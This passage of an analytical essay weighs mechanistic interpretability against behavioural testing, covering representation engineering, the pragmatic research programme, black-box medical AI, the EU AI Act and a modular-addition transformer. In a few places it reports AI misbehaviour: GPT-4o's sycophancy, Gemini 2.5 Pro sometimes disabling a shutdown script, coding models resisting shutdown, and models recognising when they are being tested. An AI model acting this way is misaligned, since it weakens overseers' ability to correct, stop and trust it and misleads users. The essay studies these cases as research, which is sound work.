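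### Breiman and Sutton on letting results lead

datapythonista, in *My NIPS write up*, traces the quarrel back to Leo Breiman, who described two cultures among statisticians in 2001. Breiman pictured nature as a box that turns inputs into outcomes. Most statisticians assumed a fairly simple formula for what happens in the box, fitted the formula to their data and then drew conclusions about nature from it. A minority, which he joined, treated the contents of the box as unknown and judged a model by how well it predicted new cases.

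Breiman worried that a formula can be easy to read and still be wrong about nature. Suppose a statistician has 30 measurements for each patient and wants a formula that uses five. There are 142,506 ways to choose the five, and several of the resulting formulas may fit almost equally well while implying different causes of illness. It is then hard to justify picking one and calling it an explanation. Breiman thought a more accurate model was a better source of information even if nobody could read it. The statistician could still learn from such a model, for example by scrambling one of the measurements and seeing how much worse the predictions became.

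Breiman's argument is a strong one against choosing a worse model because it is readable, and so against part of what Caruana wanted. It applies less to trained networks, because Breiman's closed box was nature, and a network is a second box that people made and can open. Someone can agree with Breiman and prefer the most accurate model, and still try to find out how it works.

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by reward), made a similar argument about building AI in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers had repeatedly tried to build human knowledge of the task into their systems. That helped for a while, but general methods that could use more computing power eventually worked better. Sutton also thought the contents of minds are too complex for simple accounts of them to help much in building AI.

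Critics have used this to argue against interpretability. They expect simpler systems with more computing power to overtake any special-purpose improvements that researchers design from its insights. Potts disagrees that such improvements have to be special-purpose. His example is word order in transformers. Attention alone ignores order, so developers have to supply each word's position. Early models used absolute encodings, which mark each word as the first, second, third and so on. A model that learns a separate marker for each of 2,000 positions has none for position 2,001. Researchers studied the limits of this approach and what models had learned, then developed encodings that handle much longer texts. Potts says that simply scaling up absolute encodings would not have been enough.

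The example is an answer to the critics, because better encodings are as general as anything Sutton recommended and make it possible to use more computing power. But Potts counts the research as interpretability "in a broad sense", which covers almost any careful analysis of a network. The research is good evidence that engineers benefit from understanding their systems, but only weakly supports the claim that they need to recover whole algorithms from the weights.

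Potts gives engineers more credit for safety than he gives his own field. In 2025 OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. People noticed this from its behaviour, traced the causes by informal analysis and fixed it through further training and new standing instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody analysed the model's internal circuits to do this. Potts writes that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely in the near term on large teams of people and AIs trying to make it misbehave. He would also invest in interpretability for the long term, because he expects behavioural tests to start failing as stakes rise and situations become more adversarial.

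### Studying networks from the top down

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that AI researchers should begin with a network's high-level properties and go down to details only where they must. They don't think engineers should ignore what goes on inside a network, but they think most people who look inside start with the details. They argue that networks are complex systems, in which huge numbers of parts affect one another through many weak connections. Such systems have emergent properties, which appear only when there are enough parts. Meteorologists don't follow each molecule of air, and few psychologists explain behaviour by adding up the contribution of every neuron. Hendrycks and Hiscott add that a model too big to summarise may have no explanation short enough for people to grasp.

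Weather forecasting doesn't fit the argument perfectly. Forecasters ignore molecules, but they still model a mechanism made of larger parts, since they divide the atmosphere into cells and calculate how air, heat and moisture move between them. Biology is no clearer a precedent. Changing a single letter in one gene causes sickle-cell disease, and doctors would understand the illness much less well if biologists had studied only organs. Kästner and Crook cite the life sciences to support taking networks apart, while Hendrycks and Hiscott cite them to oppose it. Biologists do whatever works at each level, so AI researchers can't use the comparison to decide which level to study.

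Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to study representations, which are patterns of activity spread over many units, rather than single neurons or circuits. They favour a method called representation engineering, which Hendrycks helped to develop. A common version starts with pairs of contrasting prompts. For example, a layer with only two units might have average activations of (3, 1) when the model is prompted to be honest and (1, 2) when it is prompted to lie. Subtracting the second average from the first gives the direction (2, −1).

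An engineer can use this direction to check for lying. Twice the first activation minus the second is 5 for the honest average and 0 for the lying one, so a score near 0 suggests lying. The engineer can also steer the model by adding (2, −1) to its activations, which turns the lying average into the honest one. Real layers have thousands of units and the two groups overlap, but the arithmetic is the same. Neither use shows how earlier layers produced the pattern or what later layers do with it.

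Hendrycks and Hiscott say that researchers have used representation engineering to make models more honest and more resistant to attacks, and to remove dangerous knowledge from them. They conclude that safety can progress without mechanistic understanding, because engineers can set a safety objective and check directly whether a model's representations meet it.

All this work uses activations, so it is a study of internals. Hendrycks and Hiscott reject one way of studying internals, but their article does not support the view that behavioural tests are enough. They also disagree with mechanistic researchers less than the article's title suggests. Many of those researchers gave up on single neurons some time ago and now look for features, which are also patterns of activation. The two sides still disagree about whether to trace how one pattern leads to another.

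Hendrycks and Hiscott argue against tracing by pointing out that models often behave much the same after researchers remove entire layers. They infer that we learn less from single components than from the organisation of the whole. But removing layers shows that other parts can compensate, which makes it harder to find out what each part does, and the removed layers may still have had identifiable functions.

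Hendrycks and Hiscott's more troubling argument is that summarising a model by its main features leaves out the long tail of unusual situations for which no simple rule gives the right answer, and risks often come from such situations. They use this argument against mechanistic explanations, but it also applies to their own method. A single direction for honesty is a very short summary, and it may fail in unusual cases that the prompts didn't cover.

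They want funders to judge mechanistic work by its record, which they consider poor, and to plan as if it will fail. They don't ask researchers to stop the work entirely.

### The pragmatic programme

Seven months later, Neel Nanda and his colleagues at Google DeepMind, one of the leading mechanistic interpretability teams, said in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they no longer aimed to completely reverse-engineer networks. They said this work had progressed less than they had hoped and was one bet among several, but they didn't claim that it was impossible or that others should stop.

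They had several technical reasons. A layer can represent more concepts than it has units, so the concepts overlap. When one part of a network is switched off, other parts often compensate, which the team calls self-repair. This makes experiments meant to establish causes harder to interpret. Newer models also write out long chains of reasoning, use tools and act over many steps, with some randomness at each step. An explanation of how a network produces one word covers only a tiny part of that. Models had also begun to behave in ways that safety researchers had only theorised about, such as recognising when they were being tested, so there were more urgent things to study.

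The team now starts with a goal it considers important for making powerful AI go well, which it calls a North Star. It then looks for a proxy task, something researchers can measure on today's models that would show progress towards the goal. For example, developers may want to control what a model learns from flawed training data. In one project, researchers trained a model on data in which every example contained a misleading cue, and tried to stop the model from learning the cue without changing the data. Several ideas failed before the researchers succeeded by removing the directions in the activations that corresponded to unwanted concepts.

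A proxy task can also test an explanation. Two researchers whom the team supervised compared where the predictions of an ordinary language model differed from those of a version trained to reason. Most of the large differences came at the start of certain sentences, especially those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model backtracks to reconsider. The ordinary model continued quite well when given "Wait", so the researchers guessed that it could already backtrack but couldn't tell when to do so. They then had the ordinary model write the text and used the reasoning model only to signal when to backtrack. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

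The researchers in that project did not recover the algorithm either model uses to solve problems, but they did learn something true about what the training had changed. The team thinks partial understanding of this kind is usually enough. In its view, a network has some clear structure that accounts for the main features of its behaviour, along with a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also matter for performance. Researchers have had success with the clear structure but made little progress on the rest. The team is willing to ignore the messy part or to put limits on the harm it can do. Ignoring it is risky if Hendrycks and Hiscott are right that danger often comes from unusual cases, so it matters a good deal whether anyone can find such limits.

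The team also recommends trying the simplest method first, even if it doesn't involve internals. Its model Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down while it worked through a set of maths problems, which could look like self-preservation. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and found that the model was confused because it had been told both to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. When they changed the prompt to say that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied. They did not go on to examine its activations. Another organisation later found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted even with the clearer prompt, so the explanation may not hold for every model.

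Nanda's team uses Anthropic's suppression of evaluation awareness as its main example of interpretability being useful without deep understanding. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda says that the ambitious research contributed basically nothing to it, and that a simple subtraction of activations was enough.

### What the pragmatic argument depends on

The team bases its approach on the beliefs that the priority is to make artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks) go well and that research should pay off within about ten years. It gives some weight to such AI arriving within two to five years, which adds to the urgency. It also believes that long-term progress generally breaks down into shorter steps, and that researchers move faster with feedback at each one.

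Someone who studies networks because science ought to explain them doesn't share the first belief. The team admits that its talk of goals and impact is less relevant to such a person, though its warning about self-deception still applies. The pragmatic argument is advice about what to do first, for people who are mainly worried about safety and think time is short. It doesn't refute the view that AI research should explain trained networks.

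The belief about short steps can be challenged even on practical grounds. A commenter on the team's post asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict, before they had invented their theories, how those theories would change the world, and considering only plans that would work within ten years. The team concedes that undirected research may produce the most important discoveries, and says its members disagree about how much of it there should be. But it argues that researchers already do too much of it because they enjoy it. It suggests that researchers explore freely for about two weeks and then look for a task that would confirm the result, so that they don't get lost.

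The team's post contains a good counterexample to its own advice. Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic, which the team considers unusually successful, finds objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end but not for guiding the work. In one project, the group set out to learn what a chatbot's assistant character is, and spent a month or two trying things without a clear goal. The group eventually found a direction in the activations that seemed to represent the character, and only then asked whether strengthening it would make the model harder to trick. The team accepts that the project might have gone nowhere if it had started with a task. It attributes the group's success partly to good judgement and early access to new models, which most researchers lack.

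### Whether the metric replaces the understanding

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 blog post by yogesh, criticises the pragmatic programme from the standpoint of people who want to understand networks. It distinguishes two ways to judge research, by what researchers have learned about a model and by how far they have moved a chosen measure, such as how often the model deceives. Pragmatic researchers hope to do well on both. But on the second, work on internals has to compete with changing the prompt, which is faster and less expensive. yogesh predicts that the projects that survive will be those that moved the measure, whether or not anyone learned anything, and that people will eventually stop asking what was learned.

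The post's main example is a method that Anthropic published in May 2026, which trains a language model to translate activations into ordinary text. The text is easy to read, but Anthropic acknowledges that nobody can tell which part of an activation led to which part of the translation, and that the translator might describe thoughts that aren't there. In yogesh's view, such a tool doesn't explain the model and may mislead people who use it for monitoring. The limitation is real, but that doesn't mean proxy tasks caused it. A good proxy task might even expose the problem, for example by checking translations of a model's activations against hidden goals that researchers had planted in it.

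The Google DeepMind team anticipated part of this objection. It warned that a lie detector might score perfectly on a test but catch only models that openly write "I should lie now". It also argued that some tasks can measure understanding directly, such as discovering a planted goal or predicting what an intervention will do. But it admits in a footnote that researchers in one such exercise received documents that included the suspicious ones used to plant the goal, so some solutions amounted to an elaborate search. This supports yogesh's complaint better than the post's example does, because people could succeed at a task meant to test understanding without understanding much about the model.

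Still, yogesh goes too far in concluding that researchers should commit either to understanding the network or to improving a metric. The project on reasoning models did both, since its result would have been hard to get if the explanation had been badly wrong. The danger is that a company or funder will continue only the projects that improve safety metrics. Researchers who want to explain a network would then have to justify every month of work by beating a cheaper method at something else. The team agrees that some fraction of the field should follow its curiosity, but that fraction will be small if nobody funds it.

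## The case that users and deployers need not study internals

Most organisations that use neural networks, unlike researchers at AI companies, have neither access to the networks' activations nor the skills to study them. Several philosophers and doctors have argued that these organisations don't need to study the internals. Passengers, similarly, board aircraft without knowing how a jet engine works. On this view, science may well have to explain trained networks, but that is a job for specialists. A deployer needs good evidence that the network does its task reliably, an understanding of where that reliability ends, and someone who will take responsibility when the network fails.

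For a hospital buying a network to spot broken bones on X-rays, good evidence might be a trial at similar hospitals in which the network found 95 of every 100 fractures and raised few false alarms. The hospital should also know whether anyone tested the network on small children, and who will investigate if it misses a fracture. It can learn all of this without examining the network's weights, but it must still check that its patients resemble those in the trial and keep watching for errors afterwards.

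### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors have long used treatments without knowing how they work. People who want medical AI to be explainable often compare it to a consultant, who can tell a doctor why a finding matters and justify the answer from medical principles. London thinks this standard suits structural engineering, where experts know most of the relevant causes and can use them to justify a design, but doctors know much less about the body. Psychiatrists have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and nobody is sure why it works.

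London adds that an untested explanation can do harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to milder operations for breast cancer because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. A series of clinical trials eventually showed that they were wrong. Doctors' reasoning can also be opaque. When a patient is older or sicker than the people in a drug trial, the doctor has to adjust the treatment by judgement, and an equally qualified colleague might judge differently.

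London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice". Suppose that 100 of the people a clinic scans have cancer. A readable model detects 85 of them and an opaque network detects 92, with the same number of false alarms. The clinic would need a very good reason to choose the readable model, which would miss seven more cancers.

The mastectomy example is a good argument for testing explanations, but not for doing without them. It also sets a high standard for AI, because the trials that refuted the surgeons' theory measured patients' outcomes, whereas a network with an impressive score may only have matched the labels on a set of old scans. Other ethicists suggest that preferring the most accurate black box may itself be a "lethal prejudice", to use London's phrase, because patients may sometimes do better when their doctors use a less accurate system that they can interpret.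 Trials that compare patients' outcomes could settle this case by case, and London himself considers careful empirical validation the most important task.

His argument concerns what doctors need in order to treat people. It gives pharmacologists no reason to stop studying how lithium works.

### Reliability as a ground for trust

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, argue that transparency can't solve the problem of whether to trust an algorithm. Suppose a black box, A, classifies skin lesions, and an engineer adds a second program, P, which draws a heat map or a decision tree to show how A reached its result. The doctor has no reason yet to believe that P's account of A is true, because P might group cases misleadingly or ignore variables that matter. If she had to see inside A before trusting it, she would seem to have to see inside P as well, and a third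 program that explained P would raise the same question.

This regress is less serious than it sounds, because P can be something anyone can read, such as a decision tree with five branches. The doctor still lacks evidence that A follows the same steps as the tree, but researchers can look for it by changing something inside A and seeing whether the output changes as the tree predicts. Durán and Jongsma's argument is a good reason to test explanations before relying on them, but it doesn't show that explanations add nothing.

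They also point out that people who build and use software routinely ignore most of its inner workings. A doctor reading blood test results doesn't need to know the format in which the program stores them, and neither do most of its programmers. But somebody could look up the format if it mattered, whereas nobody can look up the algorithm that a trained network uses.

Their own proposal is "computational reliabilism", which holds that people may believe a system's results if the system is reliable, and that evidence of its reliability can come from outside the algorithm. In earlier work on computer simulations, Durán and Nico Formanek listed several kinds of evidence. Engineers can check that the program does what its designers intended and that its results match observations. They can also test whether small changes in the assumptions greatly change the results, consult the system's record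 of successes and failures, and draw on expert knowledge. A hospital could ask a supplier for most of this evidence.

Reliability doesn't settle what a doctor should do, as Durán and Jongsma acknowledge. A network might reliably predict that an operation will give an elderly patient four more months to live, but whether to operate still depends on how the patient would spend those months and what else the patient wants. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, find some of the argument compelling but still see reasons for fear, including this gap between a justified belief and a justified action. Durán and Jongsma, in *Response to our reviewers*, report that several commentators worried about offering reliability as an alternative to transparency. The worry is reasonable, since evidence of reliability comes from cases people have already tried.

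### What people want from an explanation

The philosopher Maya Krishnan argued in 2020 that people ask how a system works because they want to catch its errors, prevent discrimination, or decide whom to believe when a doctor and a machine disagree. She thinks the idea of interpretability is unclear and that people can often pursue these aims more directly without it.

Discrimination illustrates her point. Suppose a bank's network approves loans for 60 per cent of men and 45 per cent of women who have the same incomes and repayment histories. The bank can discover this from its own records, and it should act on the difference whatever the network's circuits look like. A bank with a perfectly readable formula would have to make the same comparison, because a formula that doesn't use sex can still disadvantage women through something associated with sex, such as part-time work.

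Krishnan's argument has to succeed separately for each aim, and it is less convincing when a doctor disagrees with a network's answer about one patient. The doctor can learn from the network's record how often it is right, but not whether it is right about this patient. A true explanation of the network's answer could help her decide.

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, doubt that current tools can give a doctor a useful explanation of a network's decision. A common tool draws a heat map over an X-ray to show which areas most influenced the network. If the map is brightest over a patch of lung that looks infected, the doctor may conclude that the network responded to the infection. But the bright area also contains the edge of the heart and the grain of the image, which depends on the X-ray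 machine. The map shows where the important information was but not what it was, and people tend to assume that the network used the feature they would have looked for. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has published an extreme example, in which two heat maps of the same dog photograph look much alike, although one shows the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other the evidence for "transverse flute".

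Even an accurate explanation can distract people. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked volunteers to estimate the prices of New York flats with help from a model. Volunteers who could see the model's formula were worse at noticing its large mistakes, perhaps because they had too much to take in.

Ghassemi and colleagues would rather have hospitals validate a system thoroughly than rely on explanations of single decisions. They think explanation methods are more useful to developers and auditors who examine a system as a whole, which is roughly the division of labour that deployers want. But they were criticising the methods of 2021, and a doctor might still benefit from an explanation if researchers had first shown that it accurately described the network and improved doctors' decisions.

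### Scientists as users

Many scientists who use networks want explanations as well as correct answers. A hospital may only need to know who will develop diabetes, but a medical researcher also wants to know why. Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that a network can help explain this even if nobody understands how it works. She thinks the main obstacle is "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to what it is supposed to represent.

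The economist Thomas Schelling built a model of segregation with no hidden parts. He put two kinds of coins on a checkerboard and moved any coin if fewer than 30 per cent of its neighbours were of its own kind. The board ended up segregated, although the rule never required a coin to be surrounded by a majority of its own kind. This showed that mild individual preferences alone could segregate a city. It didn't show that any real city had become segregated this way, and knowing more about the coins wouldn't have helped. To find that out, researchers had to study why people move house, which they did many years later.

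Sullivan then compares three networks that she considers equally opaque:

- One network identifies skin cancer from photographs. Doctors already have extensive evidence that the look of a mole is connected with cancer, so the network can help them understand why a particular mole needs a biopsy.
- Deep Patient, trained on the records of about 700,000 patients, predicts 78 medical conditions. It had unexpected trouble with uncomplicated diabetes, possibly because doctors screen for it at routine check-ups. Sullivan takes this as a sign that the network partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests, and not only the causes of disease.
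- The last network guesses sexual orientation from photographs on dating websites. Given five pictures of each person, it scored 91 per cent for men and 83 per cent for women on a standard measure of accuracy. Its developers thought this supported a theory that hormones before birth influence both orientation and the shape of the face. But the network also used grooming and the way people pose for dating profiles, which have nothing to do with hormones before birth.

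People learn most from the first network and least from the last. Since the three are equally opaque, Sullivan concludes that the difference comes from the evidence outside the networks.

The comparison shows that outside evidence matters, but it can't rule out that opacity matters too, because all three networks were opaque. Researchers might have learned more from all three if they had known how the networks worked.

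The last example also depends on knowing something about the network, since part of the objection to the hormone theory is that the network relied on grooming. Sullivan accepts that people can't learn much from a network if they know only its inputs and outputs, and that researchers need a general idea of what it responds to, which they can get from tools such as heat maps. In a later paper she writes that the high-level features a model relies on matter, rather than its inner details. In *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models*, she adds that scientists need more transparency when a mistaken conclusion would do more harm. She therefore thinks scientists need to know something about how a network works, but usually far less than its full algorithm.

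Beisbart, in *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, thinks opacity is a more serious obstacle than that. He considers some networks that forecast the weather almost as well as a leading conventional model, although their makers used hardly any meteorology. If f is the function that such a network computes, its forecast amounts to this argument:

1. The atmosphere is now in state x.
2. The later state of the atmosphere depends on the present one as f describes.
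3. So the atmosphere will be in state f(x).

The conclusion follows, and the network's record is a good reason to believe the second line. But that line doesn't explain why a storm is coming. A conventional simulation would have the equations of fluid motion there instead, and those do explain storms. f may contain a similar law, but scientists usually can't tell, and Beisbart calls this opacity the central reason they lack an explanation. He points out that even if the link between a network and the weather were very well established, they still wouldn't know whether the network contained an explanation.

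Beisbart discusses one network that did contain an explanation. Researchers trained it on the orbits of the planets and recovered Newton's law of gravitation from it. But they had already built two of Newton's other laws into its design, so he describes the result as "explanation in, explanation out".

Beisbart agrees with Sullivan that scientists can learn from an opaque model by running it repeatedly. In one climate study, a model reproduced the observed warming when its inputs included human influences such as greenhouse gases, but not when the researchers left these out. This suggests that people caused at least part of the warming. The researchers could infer this without knowing how the model worked inside, but they had to know that it got the connections right and that no other important cause was missing, which already requires knowing a good deal about the climate.

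*Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty* (Jensen 2026) argues that Sullivan overstates how much these models explain. It compares them to phenomenological models, which describe how quantities vary together without showing what connects them. On this view, the missing knowledge is about causes in the world, so someone who had traced every circuit in Deep Patient would still need medical research to find out why people fall ill.

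Chirimuuta (2020), in *Prediction versus understanding in computationally enhanced neuroscience*, is more pessimistic about studying internals. Her main example is the decoder, a program that uses a person's brain signals to move a cursor or robotic arm. An early decoder assumed that each brain cell has a preferred direction, and that stronger firing means more movement in that direction. If a "down" cell fires strongly and a "left" cell fires moderately, anyone can see that the arm should move down and slightly to the left. Some of the decoder's assumptions were false, but scientists could reason with it. Networks trained on recordings of brain activity control movement faster and more accurately, but they don't show scientists what the cells encode.

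Chirimuuta doesn't expect better tools to remove this trade-off. Even if someone wrote out the whole function such a network computes, it would have so many terms that a scientist couldn't foresee its consequences without calculating them. That forecast is about a complete account, and a shorter, less complete one might still be useful. For now, a paralysed patient should want the more accurate decoder, while a neuroscientist who wants to know what brain cells encode may learn more from the less accurate one.

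Scientists who only want predictions are in the same position as hospitals. Those who want to explain something in the world need to know more about what the network responds to. But they often need new evidence about the world even more, and studying circuits can't supply that.

### The asthma fault and Rudin's alternative

The pneumonia network that Caruana worked on in the 1990s is the best-known warning to deployers. He and his colleagues refused to use it after a readable set of rules learned from the same records predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma. Those patients had done well because they got intensive care, so a hospital that sent them home based on that prediction would have endangered them.

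In 2015, Caruana and other colleagues returned to the problem with a model that adds up a separate contribution from each factor, so doctors can inspect and correct each one. It was about as accurate as the opaque methods they compared it with. It too had learned to predict a lower risk for patients with asthma, and also for those with a history of chest pain.

Tests on old records would have missed the fault. So would a silent trial, in which the network makes predictions while doctors carry on as usual, because the doctors would have kept giving asthmatics the intensive care that lowered their risk. But the hospital could easily have found the fault by taking the records of 100 patients without asthma, changing the entry to "asthma", and running the network again. If the predicted risk fell, any lung doctor would have questioned the result.

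Someone would have had to think of asthma or try every entry in turn. Trying every entry is feasible with 40 factors, but some faults may appear only when factors are combined, and there are 780 pairs. With a readable model, people don't have to guess. But the hospital could have spotted the problem before running any test by asking what the network predicted. It predicted who would die given the usual care, while the hospital wanted to know who could safely go without that care. A deployer who insists on knowing a system's limits should ask this kind of question, which requires no knowledge of internals.

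Rudin drew a much stricter conclusion in *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead* (2019). She thinks it is a mistake to build a black box and then explain it with a second model, because a second model that agrees with the black box in 90 per cent of cases gives a wrong account of the other 10 per cent, and one that always agrees makes the black box unnecessary.

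Rudin also denies that people usually have to give up accuracy to get a readable model, at least when the data consist of meaningful entries such as age and income. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. Its formula is secret. Rudin and her colleagues found a set of rules that predicts arrest within two years about as accurately:

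- Predict an arrest if the person is a man aged 18 to 20.
- Predict an arrest if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences.
- Predict an arrest if the person has more than three prior offences.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

A defendant can check these rules in a minute and object if the court has counted his offences wrongly. He can also argue that using his age against him is unfair, which is harder if nobody knows what information the system used.

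London's charge of lethal prejudice doesn't apply to such a case, because the readable model is just as accurate. He and Rudin disagree mainly about how often this happens, and a deployer can find out by having someone build and compare both kinds of model. Rudin similarly would bar black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions if an equally good readable model exists, or at least make companies that sell black boxes report how well readable methods perform.

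Her proposal is a strong objection to careless buying, but it doesn't require a deployer to study a network's internals, because the deployer would instead choose a model that needs no such study. This is often possible for tables of medical or criminal records. But no one has a readable set of rules that can hold a conversation or translate a novel, so people who want a machine for those tasks have to use a network they can't read or go without.

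### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act divides responsibility between the companies that supply AI systems and the organisations that use them. Most of the relevant duties concern "high-risk" systems, such as those that score credit applications, select job applicants or sort emergency patients by urgency.

Under Article 13, providers must make these systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. They must supply instructions covering the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, the known circumstances in which it may be dangerous and, where applicable, any features that help explain its output. Under Article 14, they must design the system so that people can oversee it. The overseers should be able to understand its limits, guard against trusting it too readily, overrule it and stop it.

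Deployers have their own duties under Article 26. They must follow the instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority, monitor the system in use, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system is dangerous, they must tell the provider and suspend it. Under Article 86, a person seriously affected by a decision can ask the deployer for a clear explanation of the system's role and the "main elements of the decision". This right covers most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, so a rejected borrower would have it.

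These duties were originally due to start in August 2026. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment, in force since 27 July, had moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to the listed uses, such as credit scoring, and the later one to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Article 86 is in a separate chapter on remedies, so it is less clear whether people can rely on it before the other duties begin.

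None of the four articles requires anyone to examine weights or activations. A provider can meet most of Article 13's specific requirements by testing the system and describing its limits, and has to describe features for explanation only "where applicable". This counts against a much stricter reading of the article, on which nobody can properly interpret an output without knowing how the network produced it.

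Article 86 looks more demanding, because a lender that can't say why its network gave a low score may struggle to give the main elements of its decision. A 2025 judgment under the EU's older data protection law suggests how courts might handle this. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused someone a contract after an automated credit check. The EU's Court of Justice held that the person was entitled to an intelligible explanation, and that a complex formula would not be enough. The court said it might suffice to tell the person how far different personal data would have changed the result. A lender can work that out by changing the inputs and running the network again.

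The law therefore broadly follows the division of labour that deployers want. This shows what legislators were willing to demand, but it doesn't establish what users need to be safe.

### When the specialists don't understand the product either

Airline passengers don't need to know how an aircraft works because engineers do. Early jet travel shows the danger when engineers don't know enough. In 1954 two Comet airliners broke up in flight, and nobody knew why. Investigators put a fuselage in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure to imitate flights until the metal cracked. The cause was fatigue, which the designers had underestimated. Because specialists had found out what was happening inside the metal, manufacturers could change their designs, and later passengers were safer.

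A hospital whose network fails strangely can call the developer, but the developer may not be able to explain the failure either. The comparison with aircraft therefore supports deployers only if somebody can explain network failures as the investigators explained the Comet's. It gives deployers a reason to leave that work to specialists, but it doesn't show that the specialists have done it.

Medicines are a closer match, because doctors prescribe some that nobody fully understands. They can do this because a drug is the same substance from year to year, has a stated use and dose, and has been through trials. Doctors also watch for side effects and, when patients take lithium, measure its level in their blood. According to London, about nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, and half of those that reach the last stage of trials before approval fail there. Anyone who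 wants hospitals to accept unexplained networks as they accept unexplained drugs should expect to meet a similar standard.

A network that reads one kind of scan could be tested in a long trial. A general chatbot is harder to test this way because people use it for many tasks, such as getting legal or medical advice. Its developer may also replace it after a few months, and the evidence from the trial would then apply to a product that nobody uses any more.

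In 2019, the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain pointed out another problem, which he calls "intellectual debt". People take on this debt when they use an answer now and leave the explanation for later. A single debt may be harmless, as it often is when nobody knows how a drug works, but debts cause trouble when they interact. Ten drugs can form 45 pairs, and 100 drugs can form 4,950. If people know how the drugs work, they can predict many of the dangerous combinations. Otherwise, they have to test each pair or wait for patients to fall ill.

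Networks can interact too, when one system's output becomes another's input. Even simple programs can have surprising effects this way. In 2011 two booksellers on Amazon used software that set each seller's price based on the other's, and the price of a book about flies climbed above $23 million. Each seller's rule was easy to understand and probably seemed sensible on its own. If the sellers had used networks that nobody could explain, the cause of the price rise would have been harder to find, and the rise itself even harder to foresee.

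The case for leaving explanation to others is weakest where networks from different organisations interact. A hospital or a bank can test its own network for its own purpose, but it can't test every combination with other organisations' networks, and it has little reason to pay for research that would mostly benefit them. Zittrain doesn't think society should refuse all intellectual debt, which is reliance on things that work without our knowing why, only that it should keep track of it. Deployers could help without tracing circuits, for example by recording which unexplained systems they depend on and favouring suppliers who let outside researchers study their networks.

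## Whether a trained network has an explanation people can grasp

Nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. If large networks have no explanation people could follow, AI research isn't failing when it doesn't provide one, and Amodei would need some other way to limit the errors a model can make. Those who think knowing the design and training is enough would win the argument by default. Deployers would lose their best reason for leaving the work to specialists, because the specialists couldn't do it either. But doubt about whether such an explanation exists doesn't cancel the duty. Doctors study diseases that may be incurable, and AI researchers could likewise owe a serious attempt at explanation.

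### Terabytes of weights and a paragraph of explanation

Hendrycks and Hiscott, in their AI Frontiers article, doubt that there is an explanation people can grasp. An advanced model's weights fill terabytes, while an explanation people can hold in mind might be a paragraph of less than a kilobyte. Going from a terabyte to a kilobyte means shrinking the model by a factor of a billion. If anyone could do that, they argue, developers probably wouldn't have needed such a large model. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that if simple rules were enough to detect a pedestrian in a picture, people would have solved the problem ages ago. Any summary of the model's main features would also leave out the unusual cases they worry about.

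They add that people can't explain many of their own decisions. A driver who chooses one parking space over the one beside it often can't say why. So, in their view, it is only an assumption that a network reasons in steps people could follow.

People could understand an explanation of a trained network that ran to thousands of pages if it came in parts they could study separately. The manuals for an airliner are that long, and no engineer remembers them all, but engineers understand airliners because they can study the brakes without thinking about the radio. The size of a language model's file is a good argument that a paragraph can't explain the whole model, but it doesn't show whether the network divides into parts in this way.

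An explanation also doesn't have to replace the model, just as a one-sentence account of a spelling checker doesn't replace its word list. A model can therefore have a short explanation even if no short program could do its job. Hinton's remark doesn't rule out an explanation either. People failed to think of rules for spotting pedestrians, but they might still be able to describe the rules a network has found, since following a solution is often easier than coming up with one.

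Some people reply to the size argument that physicists need only a few variables to describe a gas. Lillicrap and Kording object that a gas's atoms are interchangeable. Their objection works against averaging over all of a network's parts at once, because those parts have different jobs. But the parts might be interchangeable within groups, and researchers have found a network where they nearly are. Lillicrap and Kording also allow that a simplified model of one brain function, such as eye movement, might make useful predictions.

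A more radical objection is that the only way to learn what some systems will do is to run them. Biologists have said this about ecosystems. If this were true of networks, people might still explain a network's behaviour afterwards, but they couldn't use the explanation to predict what the network would do in a new situation.

### A network that adds on a circle

Researchers have probably explained a small transformer that does modular addition more thoroughly than any other network. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained it to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113. For example, 100 + 50 is 150, so the answer is 37. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. The network has one layer and, judging by its dimensions, about 227,000 weights.

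You can think of this kind of addition as turning the hand of a clock with 113 hours. The network represents each number a as a point on a circle, with coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w is a fixed angle. It then has to get from the points for a and b to the point for a + b. Two identities from trigonometry do this:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

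Finally, the network scores every possible answer c with another identity:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

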